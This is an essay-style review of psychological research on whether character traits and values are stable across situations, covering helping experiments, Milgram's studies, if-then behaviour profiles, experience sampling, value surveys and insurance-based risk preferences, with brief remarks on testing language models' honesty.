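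Other researchers soon failed to find a similar effect. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) reports two field studies in which people who had just received an unearned reward were no more helpful than people who had not. In 1975, Levin and Isen reported that people who found a dime were more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have left behind. Weyant and Clark repeated the experiment in 1976 and found that the dime made no difference. Theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Good moods may still make people more helpful, since experimenters have also changed moods in other ways, such as having people read cheerful or gloomy statements. But there is little reason to believe that finding a dime can turn almost everyone from unhelpful to helpful.

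The evidence on smells comes mainly from a shopping mall near Albany, New York. Baron (1997), in *The Sweet Smell of... Helping*, had assistants drop a pen or ask passers-by to change a dollar, either in places that smelled of roasting coffee or baking or in places with no such smell. According to *The Cinnabon Effect Confirmed* (2012), the scented places included the fronts of a Cinnabon and a coffee shop, and the unscented places included the fronts of clothes shops. In an experiment with 116 shoppers, people were more than twice as likely to change the dollar where the air smelled good. They also reported being in a better mood there, and Baron found some evidence that mood explained part of the effect.

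Baron tried to match the locations, but he couldn't assign shoppers to them at random. Someone walking past a bakery may be taking a break, or may have change in hand from buying a coffee. Nicolas Guéguen later ran a similar study in which passers-by saw someone drop a glove. He also found more helping near the smell of pastries, but critics have questioned his work. The research on smells is suggestive, but to be convincing it would need a study in which experimenters release the smell themselves, in the same place and at randomly chosen times.

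### How large the effects are

Psychologists had long reported the effects of traits as correlations, and the effects of situations as differences between groups. Funder and Ozer put the two on the same scale in 1983. The conversion is simple when two groups of equal size either do or don't do something. Score the situation as 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and the behaviour as 1 if a person did it and 0 if not. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the proportions who did it, and *p* their average. The covariance of the two scores is (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/4. The standard deviation is ½ for the situation and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the behaviour. Dividing the covariance by both gives

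*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

If half of the people show the behaviour overall, *r* is the difference between the proportions who show it in the two groups. A correlation of 0.40, about the highest that Funder and Ozer found, could therefore mean that 70 per cent of one group obeyed and 30 per cent of the other.

The size of the result depends on which conditions we compare. The table shows what the formula gives for some of the experiments above, assuming groups of equal size.

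| Comparison | Rates | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram: learner in the next room, or teacher holding his hand down | 62.5% and 30% | 0.33 |
| Milgram: experimenter present, or out of the room | 62.5% and 22.5% | 0.40 |
| Seminary students: time to spare, or late | 63% and 10% | 0.55 |
| Milgram: experimenter orders the shocks, or teacher chooses | 62.5% and 2.5% | 0.64 |
| Isen and Levin: dime, or no dime | 88% and 4% | 0.84 |

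Darley and Batson reported a correlation of −0.37 for the seminary students, with the large middle group included. Leaving that group out raises the size of the correlation to 0.55, even though the students' behavior is the same. Trait correlations are just as sensitive to which people are in the sample. The table also adds a reason to doubt the dime result, since it is hard to believe that ten cents affected people twice as strongly as the presence of the man ordering them to give electric shocks.

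Funder and Ozer's comparison shows that Mischel's followers could not consistently dismiss a correlation of 0.40 as negligible for a trait while treating effects of the same size in Milgram's laboratory as proof of the power of situations. It doesn't show whether traits or situations matter more in general, because experimenters choose situations that they expect to have an effect. Answering that question would require sampling situations in proportion to how often people meet them. The comparison also doesn't show that traits are broad, since a questionnaire could correlate at 0.40 with honesty in exams and not at all with honesty at cards.

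The two effects also account for separate shares of the variation in behaviour. If a trait and a situation are independent and each correlates at 0.40 with some behaviour, each accounts for 16 per cent of the variation, which leaves 68 per cent for everything else. Some of that remainder may come from people responding differently to the same change in situation. To find out, an experimenter has to measure personality and vary the situation in the same study.

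### Situation and personality in one experiment

In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (2021), Markowitz and Levine varied whether students could cheat safely. They gave 114 students at the University of Oregon four minutes for a matrix task with 20 grids, only ten of which had a solution. The students expected 25 cents for each grid they solved. Some shredded their worksheets and reported their own scores, while the others handed everything in. All of them filled in a questionnaire that included Honesty-Humility, the trait that predicted lying for money in the studies that Heck and colleagues combined.

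The students with shredders claimed to have solved 2.65 grids on average, while the others had actually solved 1.80. The difference is 0.51 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25. But the students without shredders also claimed more than they had solved, 2.30 on average, whether through carelessness or cheating. If we compare the two groups' claims, the difference shrinks to 0.20 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.10, and is no longer statistically significant. Leaving out two students who made unusually high claims raises the difference to 0.35 standard deviations, still not significant by the usual standard.

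The results for personality are hard to interpret. Among students who handed in their work, those who scored higher on Honesty-Humility had solved fewer grids (*r* = −0.40). Among those who could shred it, the correlation between the trait and the number of grids they claimed to have solved was only −0.10. If the trait restrains people from cheating, we'd expect it to matter more where they can cheat. And the stronger correlation is with the number of grids correctly solved, which nobody can raise by lying. Markowitz and Levine acknowledge that skill at the puzzle might be involved. Their evidence that personality changes the effect of the situation was borderline in this comparison (*p* = 0.054) and absent when they compared the numbers claimed in both groups.

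Markowitz and Levine then analyzed data on 5,757 people from an earlier study across many laboratories. Having the opportunity to cheat raised claims by 0.18 of a grid, and personality did not measurably change this effect. They put the effect at 0.61 standard deviations, but that figure seems to come from a measure of fit that also counts differences between laboratories. If people's claims varied about as much as in the Oregon experiment, 0.18 of a grid is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The larger dataset is therefore good evidence that opportunity increases cheating a little, but it does not support the idea that it does so mainly among people who describe themselves as dishonest.

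Stronger incentives can eliminate individual differences. Markowitz and Levine cite a 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues in which everyone with an incentive to lie lied and everyone with an incentive to be honest told the truth. Such a result is strong evidence about incentives but very weak evidence about what participants value, because the experimenters changed the consequences of being honest.

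### The dispute over character

From the late 1990s, philosophers used these experiments to argue against virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, which holds that good people have lasting virtues such as honesty and compassion. Miller (2010), in *Character Traits, Social Psychology, and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, names Gilbert Harman and John Doris as the leading figures in the debate about what social psychology implies for character. They argue, roughly, that if most people had a broad virtue like compassion, they would help others in many different situations that call for it, and trivial details would make little difference. Because experiments show that such details make a great difference, they conclude that most people don't have broad virtues.

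The challenge to virtue depends heavily on the changed details being trivial. *Morals and mood* (2017) describes the problem as behaviour being extremely sensitive to changes that are "definitely morally irrelevant", such as the smell of a bakery. Doris made the same point in an interview for WashU's *One’s circumstance and mood can impact moral behavior*, using the example of finding a quarter in a phone booth. Harman drew the more radical conclusion that there may be no ordinary character traits. Doris allowed that people may have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, which would look much like context-dependent values.

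Gopal Sreenivasan replied that most of these experiments observe each person only once, and that to find out whether someone is consistently compassionate, we'd need to watch them in several situations. He is right, but single observations can still tell us something about individuals. If 62.5 per cent of people obey with the experimenter in the room and 22.5 per cent obey when he has left, then, chance aside, at least 40 per cent of people would act differently in the two situations. The figure could be as high as 85 per cent, if everyone who obeyed in his absence would have refused in his presence. So we know that many people would have behaved differently, but not which people, or whether they would behave the same way next time.

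Sreenivasan also argued, much as Allport had against Hartshorne and May, that participants may not see a situation as the experimenter does. Rachana Kamtekar made the related objection that, in the tradition Harman and Doris were attacking, a virtue is part of how a person reasons about everything they care about, rather than a habit of performing one type of act. A student who hurries past a groaning man to keep an appointment may be reasoning badly, but still from a lasting concern for other people.

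The seminary study gives this objection some support, because Darley and Batson interviewed the students and learned that many had not seen themselves as facing a moral choice in the alley. Without such evidence, though, a defender of virtue could explain away any failure by saying that the person must have seen the situation differently. The objection works less well for Milgram's experiments, because teachers who believed in the shocks and heard the learner ask to be let out almost certainly knew that he wanted them to stop.

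Christian Miller argues that most people have "mixed traits". According to *Moral Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means their characters are neither good enough to count as virtuous nor bad enough to count as vicious. They do the right thing only some of the time, and often partly because of guilt, self-interest or a good mood. Someone with a mixed trait may be entirely predictable, for example by helping whenever they are cheerful and walking past whenever they are not.

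If Miller is right, most of our everyday judgments that people are honest or cruel are false. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues that the evidence goes against a key prediction of Miller's theory, and that our judgments converge on real psychological features of the people we judge. Those people need not be virtuous. Everyone in an office might correctly agree that Maria is more honest than her colleagues, even if she lies to some customers.

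### Relevant and irrelevant cues

These experiments bear very differently on whether values change with context, though they are often grouped together. Some change a feature that a person with fixed values could reasonably take into account. A scientist's instruction is, at least on the face of it, a reason to think the procedure is safe or important. The learner's request to leave is a reason to stop. Being late means helping a stranger will inconvenience someone else. A person who gives constant weight to obedience, other people's wishes and keeping appointments would still act differently across Milgram's conditions, just as a shopper with constant tastes buys less butter when the price goes up.

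The smell of cinnamon is not a reason to help someone or to refuse. If two shoppers meet the same stranger who needs change for a dollar, and only the one who smells cinnamon helps, something other than reasons made the difference. Only findings like this count directly against stable values, and the evidence for them is the weakest. Replications of the dime experiment failed, and Baron could not randomly assign his shoppers. The effects of authority and of the learner's protests are much better supported, but we might expect them even in people whose values never change.

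Even a solid finding that pleasant smells make shoppers more helpful could be explained without a change in values, because an irrelevant cue can also affect what people notice or what they gain from helping. Loud noise, for example, seems to narrow attention, so someone on a noisy street may not see that a stranger needs help. According to an essay in Merion West, one leading explanation of the smell effect is that pleasant smells put shoppers in a good mood, which they help others to preserve. If so, they care about their own mood and about strangers exactly as much as before. To show that values had changed, an experimenter would have to check that people noticed the need equally well and had as much to gain from helping with and without the smell, which is very difficult in a shopping mall. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can repeat the same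 request with and without an irrelevant detail as often as necessary.

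## Repeated observation and the stable patterns within variation

Experiments that observe each person only once can't show whether someone would respond to a situation the same way next time. To find out, researchers have to observe the same people repeatedly in the same kinds of situation. Interactionists did this and found that some of the variation in behavior that had looked like inconsistency follows a repeating pattern.

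### The summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright observed children at a residential summer camp and published their main results in 1994. The camp treated children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Mischel and Shoda report in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) that the children were 7 to 13 years old and that observers watched each of them for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. Mischel regards the camp data as perhaps the strongest evidence for if-then profiles.

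Earlier researchers had usually sorted situations by place and activity, such as meals or woodwork. Shoda, Mischel and Wright wanted to sort them by what mattered to the children. They asked children and staff to say everything they knew about a particular child, and picked out the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers settled on five situations: another child teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult gave a warning; an adult imposed a "time out" from the group's activity; another child made a friendly approach; or an adult gave praise. Any of these can happen at meals or at woodwork, so a pattern in how a child responds to teasing might hold in places where nobody has observed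 the child.

To measure the stability of each child's profile, the researchers first calculated how often the child responded to each situation with, for example, verbal aggression in two separate sets of occasions. They then expressed each frequency in standard deviations above or below the average for all the children in that situation. Finally, they correlated the child's five scores from one set of occasions with the five from the other. Unlike the correlations in earlier sections, which compared many people in two situations, this one compares two records of a single child.

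The second step removes each situation's average effect on children, so any variation left in a child's scores is either specific to that child or noise. If it were all noise, these correlations would average zero. The table shows the observed averages.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
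| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All the five-situation averages are statistically significant. The right-hand column shows that children also responded in their own ways to different unpleasant events, such as teasing and warnings, though its figures for whining and prosocial talk could be due to chance. The researchers couldn't compute a five-situation average for physical aggression, because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise.

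The standardised scores are easy to misread because they compare each child with the other children in the same situation. Mischel and Shoda describe one boy, Child 28, as most verbally aggressive when another child approached him in a friendly way, meaning that he was furthest above the other children in that situation. Suppose the average child responds aggressively to 40 per cent of teasing and 5 per cent of friendly approaches, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 percentage points. A boy whose figures are 40 and 15 per cent scores 0 for teasing and +2 for friendly approaches, although he is aggressive much more often when teased.

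### What an average leaves out

A well-known graph from the study shows Child 28 and another boy, Child 9. Child 9 was unusually aggressive when an adult warned him, and less aggressive than most when another child approached him kindly. The two boys were similar in overall verbal aggression, according to the caption in Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*.

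An invented example shows the information we lose by averaging. The table gives the number of aggressive responses in ten encounters of each kind, for each half of the summer.

| | Teased, first half | Approached kindly, first half | Teased, second half | Approached kindly, second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Max | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

A counsellor who knew only the averages would expect five aggressive responses in ten from both boys in both situations, and would be off by three each time. Another month of observation would only make the counsellor more confident in the average of five. With separate figures for each situation from the first half, the counsellor could predict the second half exactly. The averages also depend on how often each situation occurs. If Leo and Max join a group where nobody teases and everyone is friendly, Leo's average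 falls to two and Max's rises to eight, though neither boy has changed.

Mischel argues that such patterns are clues to what people want. He imagines one person who is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those with power over him, and another who does the reverse. They may be equally aggressive on average, but we would guess that their motives are very different. Questionnaires can miss differences in these patterns. Wright and Audrey Zakriski found in 2001 that teachers' ratings of problem behaviour did not distinguish between boys who misbehaved equally often but responded differently to pleasant and unpleasant events.

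We can estimate how much these patterns matter from Mischel and Peake's study of college students. The same kind of conscientious behaviour correlated at about 0.65 over time, and different kinds correlated at about 0.13. Suppose a student's score is the sum of three independent parts: a general level of conscientiousness, a lasting deviation in one kind of situation, and a passing fluctuation. Only the general level contributes to the correlation between different kinds of behaviour, so it accounts for 13 per cent of the differences between students. The general level and the lasting deviation both contribute to the correlation over time, so the lasting deviation accounts for 65 − 13 = 52 per cent. The remaining 35 per cent is fluctuation.

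On these assumptions, what a student reliably does in one setting but not in others accounts for four times as much of the difference between students as their general conscientiousness. But some of this setting-specific behavior may come from students' circumstances. A student who lives far from the library may return every book late and be careful about everything else. Likewise, a boy at the camp may have reacted strongly to teasing all summer because the same bully was in his cabin the whole time.

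### A fixed network behind changing behaviour

Mischel and Shoda explain if-then profiles with a theory called the cognitive-affective processing system, or CAPS. They picture personality as a network through which situations affect behaviour. The network has five kinds of mental unit: ways of interpreting people and events; expectations and beliefs; feelings; goals and values; and skills and plans for acting.

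1. A person notices some features of the situation and interprets them. When someone spills milk on a teenager in a cafeteria queue, the teenager may take it as teasing.
2. The interpretation activates some beliefs, feelings and goals, and inhibits others.
3. These units act on one another and can affect what the person notices next.
4. The active units bring up plans, and the person acts.
5. The action changes the situation, and the process continues.

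Mischel and Shoda describe a patient waiting for medical test results. She notices signs of danger and interprets them as a threat to her health, which makes her anxious. The anxiety makes her look for more signs of danger, which strengthens her interpretation. She comes to believe she can do nothing about the threat, expects the worst and begins to act defensively. Another patient in the same waiting room might notice the same things and stay calm, because in his network the link from "threat" to "I can do nothing" is weak.

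In this theory, the active units change from one situation to the next while the strengths of the links between them stay roughly the same, so behaviour can vary a great deal without any change in the underlying personality. Mischel and Shoda expect the links to change only through new learning, development or biochemical changes. They trace the links to a person's whole history of social learning, genes and temperament, so stable if-then profiles are not by themselves evidence that reinforcement produced them.

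To test whether such a network could produce the patterns from the camp, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people, each with different links, in 15 situations. The profiles had an average stability of 0.66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above 0.20. Some simulated people also had higher averages than others across situations, although the program contained no unit for a general trait. So a person can have a high average for aggression without an internal trait of "aggressiveness". The simulation shows only that a system of this kind could produce both results, and the 0.66 figure depends on how much noise the programmers added. The theory is also very flexible, since a network with enough units and links could reproduce almost any stable profile.

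CAPS allows for context-bound values but doesn't require them. Goals and values are among its units, so one situation might activate a person's concern for honesty while another might not, much as shard theory supposes. But a stable profile can also come from the other units while values stay constant. A boy who cares equally about his standing everywhere might lash out only when he thinks someone is threatening it. The camp researchers recorded what children did, which fits both explanations.

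### Students who thought themselves consistent

In Mischel and Peake's study, students who saw themselves as consistent behaved more steadily within one kind of situation, but not across different kinds. Mischel and Shoda later reanalysed the data on the 63 students' conscientiousness and compared these self-perceptions with the stability of the students' if-then profiles. Profile stability was near 0.5 among students who saw themselves as consistent and negligible among the rest.

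Mischel concluded that the personality paradox disappears. He argued that people correctly see consistency in the pattern of their own behaviour, while psychologists had been looking for it in people's rank order across situations.

The reanalysis adds less than it seems to. If someone's behaviour in each kind of situation fluctuates less, their profile across situations will also repeat more consistently, so much of the new result may follow from the old one. The figures are also lower than the rough division into 13, 52 and 35 per cent implies. Leaving out the general level, that division gives an average profile stability of 52/(52 + 35), or about 0.60, so it probably overstates how much of the variation is a lasting pattern.

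### Traits as distributions of moments

Observers can't follow adults around for 167 hours, so researchers usually use *experience sampling* instead, in which a device prompts people several times a day to answer a few questions about themselves. In an early study, Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational Consistency*, 42 people reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single reports were seldom very consistent, but people's averages tended to be highly stable over time and highly consistent across situations. People who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across others.

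Fleeson applied the method to personality. In a typical study, participants carried a handheld computer for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each report measured a *personality state*, which is a short period of acting, feeling and thinking in, say, an extraverted way. Each person's reports formed a distribution that showed how often they were at each level.

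These distributions were wide. A typical person's behaviour varied from moment to moment about as much as their emotions did, and more than people's averages differed from one another. Gori, Dewey and colleagues' *How Stable, Really?* (2022) reports a later finding by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher that the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Yet each person's average hardly changed. Fleeson found that people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another.

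The share of variation that comes from differences between people can account for both findings. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier research that put this share at 18 to 33 per cent for personality states. If it is 25 per cent, people's states at two randomly chosen moments correlate at 0.25, close to the figure for Hartshorne and May's tests. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of 35 reports in one week and 35 in the next then correlate at 35 × 0.25/(1 + 34 × 0.25), or 0.92. So the correlation of 0.9 is mostly a result of averaging.

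This stability may also come partly from routine. Most people go to the same job and come home to the same family every week, so their averages could repeat because their situations do. To separate the two explanations, researchers could follow people through a change of situation, such as a move to another city, and see whether the most outgoing people before the change were still the most outgoing afterwards.

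Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed these results into *whole trait theory*, which divides a trait into two parts. The descriptive part is the person's distribution of states, and the explanatory part is the goals, beliefs and interpretations that produce those states. The theory therefore keeps the broad traits that Mischel criticised but explains them with mental processes much like those in CAPS. It also treats the width of the distribution as part of personality, since some people are reliably more variable than others. *Consistent Across Situations?* (Xi, 2023) confirmed that people differ in consistency. Those whose extraversion or neuroticism was steady in one situation tended to be steady in others, but this did not hold for agreeableness or conscientiousness.

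### Recent tests

Honesty has received less attention in experience sampling than sociability or mood. Six studies with 2,797 participants in total, published in the *European Journal of Personality* in 2025, measured it with new questionnaires on truthful communication. Momentary truthfulness differed notably between people and between situations, and people who described themselves as generally truthful reported more of it. It also varied systematically with people's goals at the time, as whole trait theory predicts.

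This is some of the most direct evidence on how honesty varies in daily life, but it doesn't show whether people care less about the truth in some situations or care just as much but put another goal first, such as sparing a friend's feelings. The studies also rely on participants to give truthful reports of their own honesty.

Bauditz and colleagues studied a different problem, which also affects the camp results. Someone who is more anxious in situations they find threatening may interpret neutral events as threats, which psychologists call *construal*, or may actually meet more threats, which they call *contact*. To hold contact roughly constant, Bauditz and colleagues had 186 students meet on Zoom in groups of three or four once a week for six weeks, with set topics and an assistant who followed a protocol. The students repeatedly rated their own personality states and the situation,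 including how positive or adversarial it was.

Students' states changed along with how they saw the situation. When they found a meeting more positive than usual, for instance, they also described themselves as more extraverted and agreeable. The links were small to medium, and only 20 of the 36 predictions held. For 28 of the 40 combinations of state and perception, the best statistical model let the strength of the link differ from person to person, as we would expect if people have their own if-then rules. The overall pattern of links was almost the same in friendly meetings as in meetings about controversial moral dilemmas.

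Bauditz and colleagues also analysed 72,211 reports from the daily lives of 1,596 people, who noted whom they were with, where they were and what they were doing. Some of the links were stronger or weaker depending on the company, place or activity, and some reversed. So even a rule such as "if the situation seems sociable, be outgoing" may need further conditions, such as being among friends.

Bauditz and colleagues conclude from the two studies that construal is a primary driver of the links between people and situations. This conclusion seems too strong. The students rated the meeting and themselves at the same time, so a good mood could have raised both ratings. Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier work in which several such links weakened or disappeared once researchers allowed for mood. The meetings also can't have been identical, since the students were talking to one another.

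Sensors can record some features of a situation without relying on anyone's judgment. In *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017) had 54 employees of an Italian research centre wear badges that detected face-to-face contact between them. For six weeks, the employees also reported their personality states three times a day. Their agreeableness and emotional stability tended to move towards the levels of the colleagues they had been with, while their openness tended to move away. These results show that actual encounters matter too, although the states were still self-reported.

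Isabel Thielmann and colleagues gave 796 people three cheating games with a similar structure and estimated how many had cheated in each. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024), they found notable consistency and attributed it to lasting dispositions. The study fills part of a gap in earlier research on cheating for money, in which nearly every participant had made only one decision. It shows that dishonesty carries over between games that look different but offer the same kind of temptation, though not that someone who cheats in these games will also lie to a friend or steal from an employer.

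### How reliable the measurements are

Self-reports could make people seem either more or less stable than they are. Someone who always chooses high numbers will have a high average every week, whatever they do. Someone who rates themselves as fairly talkative in a seminar may mean talkative for a seminar, and the ratings would then understate how much their behaviour changes. According to the review *Personality states* (2025), people's average states agree only partly with their scores on ordinary trait questionnaires.

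Short questionnaires are also noisy, and noise looks like moment-to-moment variation. In the Zoom study, each state score came from two questions, and the estimated reliability of changes within a person was 0.71 for extraversion but only 0.41 for agreeableness. Within-person variation made up 71 per cent of the total for extraversion. Multiplying by the reliability leaves about 50 per cent, still more than the 29 per cent due to differences between people. For agreeableness, the same correction reduces within-person variation from 44 per cent of the total to about 18 per cent, compared with 56 per cent between people. Once we allow for noise, these students differed from one another in agreeableness much more than they varied from week to week, though they met in much the same situation every time.

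The large variation in daily life is probably real. Reliabilities in the bigger study ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. Even if we apply the lowest of these to the least favourable figure from earlier research, in which 67 per cent of the variation was within people, about 44 per cent remains after removing measurement error, compared with 33 per cent between people. In another comparison, Gori and colleagues followed two students for a week and found that their personality ratings varied slightly more than their moods. But extra noise in the trait ratings may explain the difference, because each trait had only two questions while each mood score combined nine or ten adjectives.

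The camp study does not depend on self-reports, but its individual profiles are weak evidence because each correlation uses only five pairs of scores. If a child's two sets of scores were unrelated, chance would produce a profile stability at least as high as Child 28's 0.49 about one time in five, and one at least as high as Child 9's 0.89 about one time in fifty. The averages over all the children are much stronger evidence. The Spearman–Brown formula gives whole-summer profiles a reliability of about 0.64 for verbal aggression and 0.32 for prosocial talk. A counsellor could reasonably plan around a child's typical triggers for aggression, but shouldn't rely much on a profile of when the child is kind.

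### Whether this rescues traits

Interactionists think that a stable rule links each situation, as a person perceives it, to what the person does. But if we can divide situations as finely as we like, some rule will fit any record of behaviour, such as "Leo hits people when they tease him on a Tuesday afternoon", and we learn almost nothing about the person by finding it. The camp researchers avoided this problem by using a few broad kinds of situation and comparing each child's pattern across two separate sets of occasions.

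Finding a stable if-then profile is even less informative for a language model than for a person. Once training has finished, the same text always produces essentially the same probabilities for the next word, so the model has a stable profile however erratic its behaviour seems. It would be more informative to learn that a few broad features of the situation, such as whether anyone will check the answer, account for most of the variation in the model's honesty. Developers could then predict how honestly it would behave in settings they hadn't tested.

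Defenders of traits can cite the if-then findings as support. The if-then rules last, differ between people and help cause behavior, which is what most psychologists meant by a trait when they used the word for a hidden tendency. Many ordinary dispositions are also conditional. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. The findings also count against situationists who think individual differences hardly matter, because children at the camp responded differently to the same kind of event and kept doing so all summer.

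A situationist can reply that the debate was never about rules of this kind. When we call someone honest, we mean honest in general, not just in exams, but most of the lasting differences among the students Mischel and Peake studied were specific to one kind of situation. Social learning theorists had expected each person to behave consistently when situations and rewards stay similar, which would produce a stable profile.

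Both answers fit the data because they answer different questions. People have lasting characters, which show in the averages and patterns of their behaviour. But a person's honesty in one kind of situation is weak evidence of their honesty in another, unless we have reason to think the person sees the two situations as alike.

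## Surveys and choices that measure values directly

Most of the studies discussed so far recorded what people did, or what they said they were doing. The argument about AI depends on a claim about what people value, but people with quite different values can behave the same way.

### Two agents who lie in the same place

Suppose an agent is honest whenever the weight it gives honesty is greater than what it would lose by being honest. Agent A gives honesty a weight of 5 everywhere, but it would lose 2 by being honest in a shop and 8 in an office. Agent B would lose 3 in both places, but the weight it gives honesty falls from 5 in the shop to 1 in the office.

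| | Weight in shop | Cost in shop | Weight in office | Cost in office | Honest in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | Shop only |
| Agent B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Shop only |

Only B has context-bound values, but both look inconsistent, so an observer who only counts lies can't tell them apart. The observer can separate them by changing the context while holding the consequences constant. If honesty carries a penalty of 3 in both places, A tells the truth in both, while B still lies in the office.

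A test that sets only one penalty for honesty can miss a change in values. An agent whose weight on honesty falls from 9 to 5 would still pass with a penalty of 3. A better test raises the penalty step by step in each context and records where the agent stops being honest. Agent A stops at 5 in both the shop and the office, while Agent B stops at 5 in the shop and 1 in the office.

Even this test measures how much the agent values honesty only relative to what it must give up to be honest. If it must give up money, and it needs money more in the office, it will abandon honesty for a smaller sum there even if it values honesty just as much. An experimenter could repeat the test with something else the agent must give up, such as time. An agent that cares less about honesty should give up less of both. The agent also acts on what it believes it could lose, so a false belief about the chance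 of being caught can look like a change of values.

Correlations across people also don't show whether values depend on context. If everyone cared half as much about honesty at work as at home, everyone's values would depend on context, yet the correlation between home and work would be 1.

I know of no study that has run the whole test on people. The closest data come from surveys of what people value and from choices in which researchers know the prices.

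### Asking people what they value

Psychologists who survey values mostly use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, for example, lies opposite universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Honesty comes under benevolence, along with helpfulness and loyalty.

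In one common questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people with different goals and rate how much each person is like them. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their answers, because the theory is about priorities and some people rate everything highly.

People's priorities are fairly stable over time. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed adults in New Zealand for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young adults in Italy for eight. Both found that people largely kept their rank relative to one another on each value, though average levels shifted somewhat.

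This is good evidence that values are stable over time, but weak evidence that they are stable across contexts. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, so the standard questionnaire asks about life in general. Someone who cares a lot about honesty at home and little at work has to average the two to answer, and could give the same average every year.

Ella Daniel and colleagues asked adolescents in Israel and Germany to rate separately how important each value was to them in the family, at school and as members of their country. The ratings differed between contexts, much more for some adolescents than for others. They differed more among older adolescents than younger ones. They also differed more among immigrants than among the majority, perhaps because home and school expected different things of immigrants.

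These ratings are the most direct survey evidence for context-bound values, and the pattern among immigrants is what we'd expect if people learn values from what each setting demands. But the questions don't account for differences in what each setting demands or offers. A girl who rates achievement higher at school than at home may want to succeed equally in both but find less to succeed at there. Asking about the same value three times under different headings also invites people to draw distinctions, and some may report what a good pupil or a good daughter is supposed to value.

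Ewa Skimina and colleagues studied single moments, using experience sampling to ask people which values their current activity expressed. This method has the same difficulty, but more severely. Activities offer different opportunities to express values, so a nurse who expresses benevolence at work and hedonism at home may have the same priorities in both places.

### What people pay to avoid risk

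Economists infer preferences from choices at known prices, and they have done this most thoroughly for risk. People weigh risk when they choose, although willingness to take risks isn't a moral value like honesty. Insurance records show thousands of households paying to avoid risk. Many policies have a *deductible*, the part of a loss that customers pay themselves. A household that accepts a higher premium for a lower deductible is paying to reduce its risk.

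In 2011, Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested whether a single level of risk aversion could explain the deductibles households chose for two kinds of car insurance and for home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis, and many households seemed more averse to risk when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars.

Their test assumed that households judge the chance of a claim correctly. A household that misjudges it can seem more averse to risk with one kind of insurance than another when it is not. Suppose a household pays $20 to lower its car deductible by $300, and its chance of a claim is 8 per cent. The lower deductible saves it $24 on average, so it needs no aversion to risk to accept. It also pays $14 for the same reduction on its home insurance, where the chance of a claim is 2 per cent and the average saving is only $6, which makes it look very cautious.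 But if it wrongly believes that the chance is 5 per cent, it expects to save $15, and both choices follow the same rule of paying less than the expected saving. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, list such beliefs as one of only two reasons for people's attitudes to risk to differ under the standard theory. The other is how quickly additional wealth loses its value to them.

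Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, relaxed the assumption by letting the probability a household acts on differ from the real one. They had three deductible choices from each of 4,170 households. For 541 households, no version of their model could explain all three choices. Among the other 3,629, the standard theory with accurate probabilities fitted two in five (about 35 per cent of the whole sample). A model with distorted probabilities fitted four in five (about 70 per cent of the whole sample), even though it included no other source of risk aversion and required that a bigger real risk always count for more. The choices suggested that households greatly overweight small probabilities.

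A looser model will always fit more households, but Barseghyan and colleagues also used an index that penalises looseness and still favoured the model with distorted probabilities. The more serious limitation is that they assumed stable preferences in order to estimate everything else, so their result shows only that most of these households could have had stable preferences.

### Six choices at an aluminium company

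Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, looked at a wider range of decisions. In 2004, the aluminium producer Alcoa gave its American employees a new set of benefits. They had to choose how much insurance to buy for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. They also decided how much of their retirement contributions to put in low-risk funds. Within each decision the options differed only in financial risk, so the researchers could rank employees from cautious to bold. The table shows the rank correlations for 12,752 employees.

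| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| Retirement funds | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

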